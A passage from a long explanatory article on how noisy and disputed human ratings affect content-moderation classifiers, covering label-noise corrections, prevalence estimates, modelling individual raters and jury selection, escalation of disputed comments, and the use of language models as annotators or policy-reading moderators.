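recorded as harmless: [(1 − a) × L0 − b × L1] / (1 − a − b)

A real violation gets the correct label with probability 1 − a and the wrong one with probability a. Averaging the two corrected losses with those probabilities cancels the L0 terms and leaves exactly L1, the loss that a perfect label would have given. The correction therefore removes the labels' bias on average, although it makes training noisier. If a and b add up to nearly 1, the labels contain almost no information, and the correction divides by a number close to zero, which makes the noise very large.

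Both corrections need the right error rates. Applying the severe pool's overall rates to the mixed comments from the earlier table lowers the soft-label score for landlord complaints, of which 10% are violations, only from 0.64 to 0.58. It also lowers the score for coded insults, of which 90% are violations, from 0.28 to about 0.1, which is further from the true share. Using separate error rates for each kind of comment would recover the true shares, but the platform would have to know about each kind and audit it.

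### Can agreement supply the error rates?

Bucarelli and colleagues, some of them at Amazon, propose to estimate the error rates from how often raters agree. For two equally common classes and raters who all make errors at the same rate, they derive a simple formula:

error rate = (1 − √kappa) / 2

A kappa of 0.5 would imply that each rater is wrong about 15% of the time. The estimated error rates can be used to correct the loss, or to calculate posterior probabilities, as in the table above, for use as soft labels.

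Moderation data fits the method's assumptions poorly. The method requires that raters are usually right, that their errors are independent, and that they mistake violations for harmless items exactly as often as the reverse. The platform must also know how common each class is, and classes that raters confuse must be equally common. But in an ordinary stream of posts, well over 99% may be harmless. The researchers suggest discarding items until the classes are balanced, but a platform can't do this without knowing, at least roughly, which posts are violations.

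Their experiments suggest small gains at best. On photographs labelled by real people, soft labels from the method gave an accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 73.6% for majority voting. The gain was larger, from 68.2% to 73.6%, on photographs of rubbish for which the researchers had generated the ratings artificially. The closest test to moderation used tweets by members of parliament, which annotators had sorted by sentiment:

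| Language | Majority vote | Posterior soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Greek | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| Spanish | 70.7% | 73.0% |

The researchers tested on 50 of the 500 tweets in each language, so the English and Greek gains each amount to less than one tweet, and the Spanish gain to about one.

### A small clean set and a large noisy one

Another option is to pay for careful, clean labels on a small sample and combine them with the large set of cheap, noisy ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) compares ways to do this with 46,232 clean labels and 878,620 noisy ones. Training on all the labels and then continuing on the clean ones alone (*fine-tuning*) worked best, with an AUC of 94.9%. Training on only the clean labels, or on all the labels mixed together, gave between 94.2% and 94.3%. The study also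 included a loss corrected with error rates estimated from the clean labels. After fine-tuning, the choice of earlier training method made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning did little to reduce bias. The researchers took random pairs of harmless comments, only one of which mentioned an identity group, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. An unbiased classifier should give that comment the higher toxicity score half the time, but every classifier did so about 68% of the time. Training on the clean labels alone gave the least bias, but by a very small margin.

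This result leaves open whether expert labels would reduce bias, because the "clean" labels were ordinary crowd votes, mostly from four or six people per comment. The noisy labels came from neural networks trained to imitate the crowd. Fine-tuning could therefore bring the classifier closer to the crowd's judgments, but it couldn't remove the crowd's own bias. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their labels clean only in the sense of less biased. The accuracy gain was also fragile. When the noisy labels agreed with the clean ones 95.5% of the time instead of 95%, the advantage of fine-tuning over mixing the labels fell from 0.6 to 0.1 points.

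A clean set can also be used to learn which raters to trust on which items. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network that sets the weight of each rater's label for each text. After the classifier takes a training step on the weighted labels, the procedure measures its errors on a clean set of 1,000 items with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce them. It groups these items by topic and true label, and prioritizes the group on which the classifier does worst.

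They tested this on questions that people might ask a chatbot, sorted into 15 categories, and on chatbot responses, labelled toxic or not. Each item had labels from three people and three language models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups and accuracy in the worst group:

| Training method | Questions: average / worst | Responses: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.8% / 66.6% | 79.2% / 59.6% |
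| Plain soft labels | 74.8% / 67.7% | 85.5% / 62.6% |
| The 1,000 known answers only | 65.3% / 54.1% | 85.0% / 67.1% |
| Learned weights | 78.4% / 69.4% | 89.8% / 77.8% |

The learned weights did best throughout, and the improvement in the worst group of responses was large. The third row may be more useful to a platform. For responses, a classifier trained on 1,000 correct labels (also with extra attention to the worst group) beat one trained on majority votes for more than 28,000 items. The votes were unusually poor because language models made up half of each panel and labelled responses worse than the people did. For questions, which had 15 categories to learn, 1,000 labels weren't enough.

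The method assumes that at least one rater gave each item the correct label. If all six mislabelled a landlord complaint, every weighting would produce the same wrong label. The platform could still find the error using the known answers, but it would have to replace the label, not just reweight the votes.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

Correcting a total is easier than correcting individual labels. Suppose reviewers flag 2% of a random sample of views, and an audit shows that they have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The flagged share consists of the violations they catch and the harmless views they wrongly flag:

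flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. A sample of 10,000 views would contain about 127 violations, of which the reviewers would catch 101. They would also flag 99 harmless views, for a total of 200 flagged views.

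The correction depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is really 99.5%, the true rate is 1.9%, and if it is 98.5%, the true rate is 0.6%. To measure a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point, experts would have to check about 1,500 harmless views. The audit has to be even larger when violations are rarer than in this example, as they often are on large platforms. Nguyen and colleagues at Meta put the rate at "often below 0.1%".

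Ignoring reviewer error can also create false trends. If better training raised reviewers' sensitivity from 70% to 85%, they would catch about a fifth more violations, and the platform would appear to be getting worse. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook's system gave unbiased estimates of violation rates in experiments even when reviewer quality changed. The system can therefore adjust for changes in individual reviewers' accuracy, but it would still count a misreading that most reviewers share as a real violation.

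YouTube publishes a similar figure, the *violative view rate*, which is the share of views on videos that break its rules. In early 2021 it was 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", though his conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, apparently confusing it with the margin of error. He notes in a footnote that he did not evaluate the quality of the human reviews. He also had no access to the underlying data.

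Barnett thought errors were unlikely to be common, because reviewers can consult experienced colleagues and language specialists, and YouTube audits their decisions. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure sensitivity or specificity. Given the published rate, reviewers can't be wrongly flagging more than about 0.18% of views, but they could be missing many more violations. Deodhar and colleagues found missed violations to be by far the more common error among Google's video reviewers. If reviewers made no false flags but caught only half of the violations in the sample, the true rate would be 0.36%, far outside the published margin of error.

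## Is disagreement an error to remove or an opinion to keep?

Correcting raters' errors makes sense only if each comment has one right label. A simple argument for this view is that a platform has one content policy, and whether a comment stays up shouldn't depend on which five people happened to rate it. When raters split over the landlord comment, either some of them have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't settle the case, and clearer instructions would help with both. Raters can apply a policy they disagree with, just as a tax inspector can allow a deduction they think is unfair.

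The opposing view is that much of the disagreement comes from people who see the matter differently and would give the same answers if asked again. A majority label records one side's view as the truth and hides the other. Better guidelines don't avoid this, because somebody has to decide whose view they adopt. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add that voting can produce inconsistent labels even when every rater is consistent. If most of one panel finds a certain phrase hateful and most of another panel doesn't, two comments containing the phrase, one rated by each panel, get opposite labels, which adds noise to the training data.

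### Opinion surveys and rule books

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that both approaches are legitimate, but that teams run into problems when they don't choose between them. *Descriptive* labelling surveys raters' own beliefs. *Prescriptive* labelling tells raters to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its content policy. A project that doesn't choose ends up with labels that are neither a proper survey nor a consistent application of a rule.

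The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three sets of instructions, 20 to each, and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

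Giving raters a short definition did not reduce disagreement. They disagreed as much as raters who gave their personal feelings, and the tweets that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Raters who had only a definition were probably still giving their own opinions, and the same may be true in crowdsourced datasets whose raters got little else.

The detailed guidelines made a large difference. The agreement figures imply that the less common answer made up roughly a fifth of the labels in every group, so the guidelines seem to have had more effect on which tweets people flagged than on how many.

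This is good evidence that raters can put their opinions aside when properly instructed, but it is not evidence that they interpret the instructions correctly. Everyday moderation may also be harder, since the trained teams in Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter study had a written policy and still reached a kappa of only 0.50.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Prescriptive labelling can require long guidelines, which raters need time to consult. The ones a whistleblower leaked from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Raters will still have to use their own judgement in cases the guidelines don't cover. Descriptive labelling, like any survey, requires the team to decide whose beliefs it wants to know, and representing them may take dozens or even hundreds of raters per comment. It also makes a low kappa less useful as a warning of poor labelling, because the low score may just reflect real differences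 of opinion.

### How much of the disagreement is opinion?

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected five toxicity ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They found some disagreement on 85% of the comments, which seems to suggest that people can't agree about toxicity.

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because raters chose from five grades and a comment counted as disputed unless all five raters picked the same one. If every rater had a 68% chance of picking a comment's most common grade, about 85% of comments would be disputed. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot. Most of the disagreement was mild. The median variance was 0.8, the variance of four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "moderately toxic".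 The researchers call a variance of 3 or more widespread disagreement, and 7.5% of comments reached that level, but four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "extremely toxic" are enough to give a variance of 3.2.

Another question in the survey gives better evidence of settled opinions. Participants said whether each comment should be allowed online at all, and 30% wouldn't remove any comment. About a tenth of this group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". These people apparently object to removal itself, and a better definition of toxicity wouldn't change their minds.

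The direct way to separate opinions from slips is to ask the same person twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, which includes about 100,000 repeat ratings. They define a rater's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if they could rate the comment many times without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the probability that any one answer differs from the primary label. Two answers from the same rater conflict when exactly one of them is a slip:

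share of repeats that conflict = 2 × f × (1 − f)

On comments that between 55% and 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is 17.6%. The second step removes the slips from the split. If 60% of the ratings say "toxic", then:

share of raters whose primary label is "toxic" = (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

The split is now a little clearer, but about a third of the raters still disagree with the majority, and not by chance. If everyone had answered "toxic" at random 60% of the time, raters would have contradicted themselves 48% of the time, far more often than they did.

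So a good deal of the disagreement in toxicity ratings is stable, though the exact amount is uncertain. Raters who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they are, and the method assumes that slips are equally likely for everyone rating similarly disputed comments. When the researchers tested the method on 577 comments that some people had rated three or more times, its correction moved measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure based on those people's usual answers.

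### Judging a classifier by how many people agree with it

Gordon and colleagues score classifiers against each rater's primary label instead of the majority label. Their best-known result, a fall in toxicity AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The 0.95 is for the best published model, scored in the usual way. The 0.73 is for a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer, scored against individual raters' labels. The AUC of a real model they tested both ways fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

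The imaginary classifier, which agrees with every majority, had a recall of only 0.494. The "toxic" opinions it missed all came from outvoted raters, so about half of all stable judgements that a comment is toxic concern comments that most raters would pass. Few people are outvoted on more factual tasks. The same kind of classifier would match 99.7% of individual answers about which meaning of a word a sentence uses, but only 63% of answers about whether a news article is credible.

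The researchers describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. This isn't quite right for AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments, because the imaginary classifier only answers yes or no. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of comment, one that 10% of raters find toxic and one that 40% do. Most raters find neither kind toxic, so the imaginary classifier gives both the same answer and gets an AUC of 0.50. A classifier that scored them 0.1 and 0.4 would get 0.70. Soft labels could therefore recover some of the apparent loss.

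The more important question is whether a rule that applies to everyone should be judged by its agreement with individuals. A platform has good reasons to measure that agreement, because users who think its decisions are wrong may complain or leave. Measuring it in a pilot of about 1,000 comments can also show the platform that the question it asks raters is too vague, before it pays for a million ratings.

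However, the measure has the same weakness as majority test labels when it is used to test enforcement. Where most raters share a bias, a classifier that has learned the bias scores higher than one that follows the policy. Removing accidental rating errors makes this worse, because it increases the majority's share of the ratings.

The low scores for toxicity also depend on what raters are asked. We can compare the effect of different instructions roughly, using figures from Röttger and colleagues, if we read their average agreement as the share of pairs of raters who agreed. The average share of raters in the minority must then be at least half the rate at which pairs disagreed, and at most that rate. So a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would have matched between 74% and 87% of individual answers when raters reported their feelings, and between 94% and 97% when they had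 detailed guidelines.

When a classifier removes posts under a written rule, its training labels should follow the policy, and disagreement among raters is mainly a sign that the platform hasn't explained the policy well enough. The case for keeping raters' differing opinions is much stronger when a policy team is still deciding what to forbid, or when the classifier only decides what one user's personal filter hides. In those cases the platform needs to know who disagreed, which a majority label doesn't record.

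### Models that predict each rater

A platform that has kept individual ratings can train a model to predict each rater's answer and decide later how to combine the predictions. Davani and colleagues did this by giving one language model a separate output layer for each rater. Everyone's labels train the shared part of the model, while each output layer learns only from its own rater's labels. When a new comment arrives, the outputs vote. The researchers tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three ratings per post:

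| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| Shared model, one output per rater | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Completely separate model per rater | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |

The shared model's F1 was about two points higher than the ordinary classifier's. It flagged fewer posts, which raised precision and lowered recall, and raising the ordinary classifier's threshold might have had some of the same effect. Results on six emotions were mixed, and Twitter found no significant difference between such models and majority voting in a larger test.

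Models with a separate output for each rater may be more useful for forecasting disagreement. The spread of the 18 predictions, one per rater, tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence did. However, a plain model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, so a platform that only wants a forecast doesn't need an output for every rater. The design also ties the classifier to particular people, because it has no output for raters who join later and still counts predictions for raters who have left.

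In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) give the model a short written description of the rater's demographics, online experiences and opinions instead of a name, followed by the comment. A second model identifies the group that the comment targets, and the system then predicts how raters from that group would judge it. On comments from the Kumar survey, rated from 0 to 4, this reduced the average error from 0.76 to 0.59 when predicting the targeted group's mean rating.

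A platform could use these predictions to find comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority. Some predictions would be for the wrong group. In a check of 100 comments, the second model identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. The researchers recommend using the system to help decide where to collect more ratings, and warn against using it to replace raters from the targeted groups.

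### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the platform choose whose predicted ratings count. An operator describes who should fill each of twelve jury seats, such as a Black woman or a conservative man. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the twelve ratings. It does this for 100 different juries and reports the median result.

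Researchers asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. The juries changed 13.6% of outcomes on average.

The comparison was with an ordinary classifier trained on averaged ratings, so some outcomes may have changed because the jury system is a different model rather than because different people were chosen. A fairer comparison would run the jury system twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the original raters. The comments whose outcome changed were also more contentious. Random pairs of raters disagreed on them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. The study had no policy or reference labels to judge the changes against, so we can't tell how many were improvements.

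Choosing a jury is a policy decision, because its makeup can decide whether a comment such as the Ruritanian greeting stays up. Majority voting involves the same kind of choice, but no one notices it, so using juries is more open. Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish the composition of their juries. But a user whose comment is removed would learn who was on a simulated jury but not which rule the comment broke. Gordon and colleagues also warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position.

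### Do demographics predict how a person will rate?

Choosing raters by race or gender works best if these characteristics help to predict how people rate. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in five tasks, including offensiveness and chatbot safety. They trained a language model to predict individual ratings from the text alone or from the text plus information about the rater: demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

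When the training data included other ratings by the same people, their demographics improved the model's predictions a little and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. For people who weren't in the training data, demographics barely improved the predictions.

Demographics helped with familiar raters mostly when a rater's combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic man in his sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies him, and the model can learn his rating habits without learning anything about Hispanic men.

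The jury learning experiments support the same conclusion. The average error in predicting a rating was 0.90 for the ordinary classifier, 0.81 for a jury model given only raters' groups, and 0.61 for one also given their identities. Kumar and colleagues found that setting a separate threshold for each person improved the accuracy of Google's Perspective API by 86%, compared with 22% for setting one for each demographic group.

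Fleisig and colleagues got the opposite result on the same survey data. ID numbers made their predictions slightly worse, while descriptions of the raters reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.69. They suspect their model couldn't make good use of ID numbers, which seems right given how much identities helped the jury model. The descriptions included opinions as well as demographics, and they were nearly as specific as names, since fewer than 9% fitted more than one rater. The most useful single fact was whether a rater thought toxic comments were a problem, although by itself it barely reduced the error.

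Groups can still differ on average, because a small average difference may be real but nearly useless for predicting one person's rating. Orlikowski and colleagues studied only American raters and four characteristics, so other facts about people might predict more. But a platform with no Ruritanian raters shouldn't treat ratings simulated from a demographic description as the opinions of Ruritanians. It could instead group raters by how they rate, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does by clustering people who tend to agree.

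### Sending disputed comments to people

A platform doesn't have to settle this argument for every comment if it can predict which ones will divide people. It can send those to human moderators and let the classifier decide the rest.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) make this prediction with five copies of a language model. They instruct each copy to emphasise a different concern, such as harm, free expression or the law. Each copy then decides whether to keep or remove a comment and explains why. The system measures how similar the five explanations are and whether at least four of the decisions match. The researchers are most interested in comments that produce similar explanations but different decisions. They see this pattern as a possible sign of a conflict between values, which a better model couldn't resolve.

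They tested whether the system could pick out the quarter of 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus on which human raters disagreed most. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a simple measure of how evenly the five decisions split. This is much better than the 0.54 that Bisharat and colleagues got from their classifiers' uncertainty, although on different data. But a small classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement did just as well (0.73). The system's correlation with human disagreement was 0.41, with a margin of error of about 0.05, and the similarity of the explanations alone gave 0.38, so there is little evidence that the decisions add much. Most comments in this corpus have only about four ratings, which makes human disagreement hard to measure and limits how well any method can score.

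Even a perfect forecast of disagreement wouldn't be a forecast of wrong decisions. Suppose a platform escalates a comment whenever it expects at least 20% of raters to be in the minority:

| Kind of comment | Number | Share of raters who get it wrong | Majority label | Goes to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 5% | Right | No |
| Harmless landlord complaints | 60 | 60% | Wrong | Yes |
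| New coded insults | 40 | 95% | Wrong | No |

The platform catches the 60 mistakes that divide its raters but misses the other 40. A moderator who shares the rater pool's views would wrongly remove 36 of the 60 landlord complaints, so escalated comments should go to people who know how the policy team has ruled. Once the team has ruled on landlord complaints in general, the platform can relabel its training data, and the classifier may be able to handle them even though raters would still disagree.

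Davani and colleagues found that their model's outputs varied more when its answer was wrong, with an average variance of 0.170 for wrong answers and 0.049 for right ones, where the maximum is 0.25. But they counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the raters' majority, so the result can't show whether high variance reveals the majority's mistakes.

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives each comment a set of plausible labels, chosen so that a fixed share of the sets, say 90%, contain the correct label. The platform first takes labelled comments that it didn't use for training and measures how far the classifier's score for each comment is from that comment's label, counting "harmless" as 0 and "violating" as 1. It then finds the cutoff that 90% of these gaps stay below. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. A new comment with a score of 0.83 is 0.17 from "violating" and 0.83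 from "harmless", so only "violating" is plausible and the classifier can decide. A comment with a score of 0.6 is within 0.7 of both labels, so it goes to a person.

The guarantee holds only if new comments resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, and it applies to whichever labels the platform used. With majority labels, it means that 90% of the sets will contain the raters' majority answer, even when that answer reflects a bias they share. Labels from policy experts would avoid the raters' bias, but the guarantee would still be an average over all comments. If landlord complaints make up 2% of the total, the method can get every one of them wrong and still meet its 90% target. To guarantee accuracy on landlord complaints, the platform would need a separate cutoff for them and enough expert-labeled examples to calculate it.

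## Does replacing human raters with language models remove the bias?

Platforms can now replace human raters with a language model in two ways. The first is to have the model label the training data. It reads the comment about the Ruritanian landlord and the question on the rating form, and a smaller, cheaper classifier learns from its answer. The second is to skip the rating stage, give the model the platform's written policy and ask it for a decision on each new post. Palla and colleagues call this approach policy-as-prompt.

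A platform still needs human-labelled items to test either a classifier trained on a model's answers or a model that reads the policy. It also needs past decisions if it wants to show the policy-reading model examples. If the test labels come from ordinary raters, a model can score well by repeating their mistakes.

Labeling everything with one language model is like having one rater label everything. Momentary noise nearly disappears if the platform sets the model to give its most likely answer each time. But the model's severity and its reactions to particular content affect every label, with no other raters to offset them. So the switch reduces bias only if the model is less biased than the pool of raters was.

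### The case for models

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and model labels for training classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. The comments came from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. Crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions about each comment: does it refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively? The researchers then trained four small language models on the answers. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over hostile and other comments:

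| Classifier | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of crowd labels. A much larger set of GPT-5.2 labels, which cost less than a tenth as much as the crowd's, gave better results for three of the four classifiers. The test labels were the crowd's majority votes, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on the crowd's labels. But each human training label came from a single worker, so GPT-5.2's labels were not tested against averaged ratings.

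Models can also be more consistent than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models given the same detailed definition of hate speech were not unanimous on 13.5% of conversations, compared with 23.0% for three people. People tended to file a conversation under one related category when they should have judged each category separately, an error the models avoided.

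Speed matters most when the policy changes and comments need new labels. At GPT-5.2's prices, a team could relabel all 26,000 TikTok comments for about $30. Using models also spares people from reading thousands of hateful comments, which is a good reason to use them even where their labels are no better. People still have to read the test set, but it is much smaller.

### Too lenient, too harsh, or both

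Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, audited three small open models as annotators on six sets of tweets: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each model worked under four different prompts. With the plain prompt, the errors on the two moderation tasks were:

| Task | Model | Violations missed | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
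| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient and Mistral and Qwen as overcorrecting. That fits the hate speech results, but on offensive language Mistral and Qwen also missed violations at a higher rate than they wrongly flagged acceptable content. The direction of the error depended on the task as well as the model, so a platform couldn't fix it with a single adjustment for severity.

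Zephyr labeled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, the same share as in the human labels, but only because it happened to miss about as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged. Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. Prompting Zephyr to reason step by step cut the share of hate speech it missed to 20.2%, but the same prompt slightly increased the share the other two models missed.

Kotte attributes these errors to social desirability, a tendency to give the respectable answer. That explanation is hard to test because it can account for both too few flags and too many, and the three models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The models were also scored against human labels, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of hate. These models are several generations old, and the newer model in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) was much more accurate, detecting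 92% of hateful texts. But it still tended to over-flag, with 748 false alarms and 270 misses.

GPT-5.2's ratings leaned the same way when it was asked a single, vague overall question. It called 62% of the TikTok comments about welfare and economic competition hostile. With the two separate questions, the figure fell to 34%, almost exactly the crowd's rate. But Hakimi and colleagues found that both models, under every setting, flagged comments about border control between 45 and 63 percentage points more often than the crowd did. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores. Only expert rulings could settle whether the models or the crowd were wrong.

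The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a confidence above 0.9 in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A platform that sends moderators only the comments its classifier is uncertain about would therefore catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

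Averaging several models might reduce bias if each model is biased in a different way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of more than 350 models to test whether models err independently. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Averaging may therefore help less when the models are more accurate.

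Mixing models from different families is a common remedy for shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that it had little effect on how often two models accepted the same false claim. The researchers used two methods to read models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. With one method, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly.

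Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is correct. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, scoring 70.7% against 72.0%.

The same study estimates that ten human raters are equivalent to four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors the human raters because the study treated the majority vote of 100 human raters as the correct answer and drew its simulated human panels from those same votes. A mistake that most of the raters shared therefore couldn't count as an error, while one that most of the models shared could.

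Whether a panel beats its best member varies:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 model configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every member.
- In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, a vote of three models generally matched human majorities better than single models did. Five models did slightly worse than three.

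The last of these is the closest to moderation, but it measures agreement with human raters, not with a policy. A small panel of different models seems worth using if the platform doesn't know which model is best, since finding out takes labelled data. The panel will reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of those the models share.

Models differ a good deal on hate speech. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on identical, artificially constructed sentences and found inconsistent verdicts. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about those based on education or class. Disagreement among the 13 models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) was concentrated on texts that also divided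 people, so it can help identify unclear items, though not items that every model gets wrong.

Contradictions can expose some of the errors that models share, without any human labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each label both claims true, they share at least one error. The method works like the matched comments about Ruritanians and Freedonians, and like them it misses consistent errors, because those produce no contradictions.

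### Instructions or examples?

A model that reads the policy directly could avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to condense the policy into a question. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. A quarter were chosen at random, and the rest were posts that Bluesky had moderated, similar posts that it hadn't, and posts from verified organisations.

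The researchers guided the models either with the policy or with examples of Bluesky's past decisions, ten typical ones for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. On the random posts, the results were:

| System | Full policy: precision / recall / F1 | Typical examples: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
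| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system had an F1 of 0.22. It made no false alarms but caught only 12% of the violations. The best model did equally well with instructions and with examples, but examples made Gemini and GPT about three times as expensive to run. Models that saw only one-sentence definitions of each violation flagged far too many posts, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the number. The people in Röttger and colleagues' experiment also needed more than a short definition.

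Two of the researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.81), but none of the labels came from professional moderators. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were finally labelled violations, and the two researchers had initially disagreed about 31. They settled 21 of those by discussion, and a third researcher ruled on the other ten. A few different rulings would have changed the scores noticeably, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is not meaningful, but the lead over Bluesky's system is large enough to take seriously.

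The researchers also reconstructed part of the policy, because Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules. They had a language model write detailed rules, mostly from the documentation of Bluesky's image-scanning supplier. Even with identical text, models applied the policy differently. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness for posts that another model, Qwen 3.5, cleared by citing the exceptions. A platform that chooses one of these models is therefore also choosing how its policy is interpreted, probably without noticing. When two of the researchers judged which decisions were better across a range of such disagreements, they often disagreed with each other too (kappa 0.27).

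Specialised safety models did worse. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised this to 0.24, still well below the general-purpose comparison model's 0.44. Its earlier training apparently still influenced its decisions after the instructions changed.

### What precedents add

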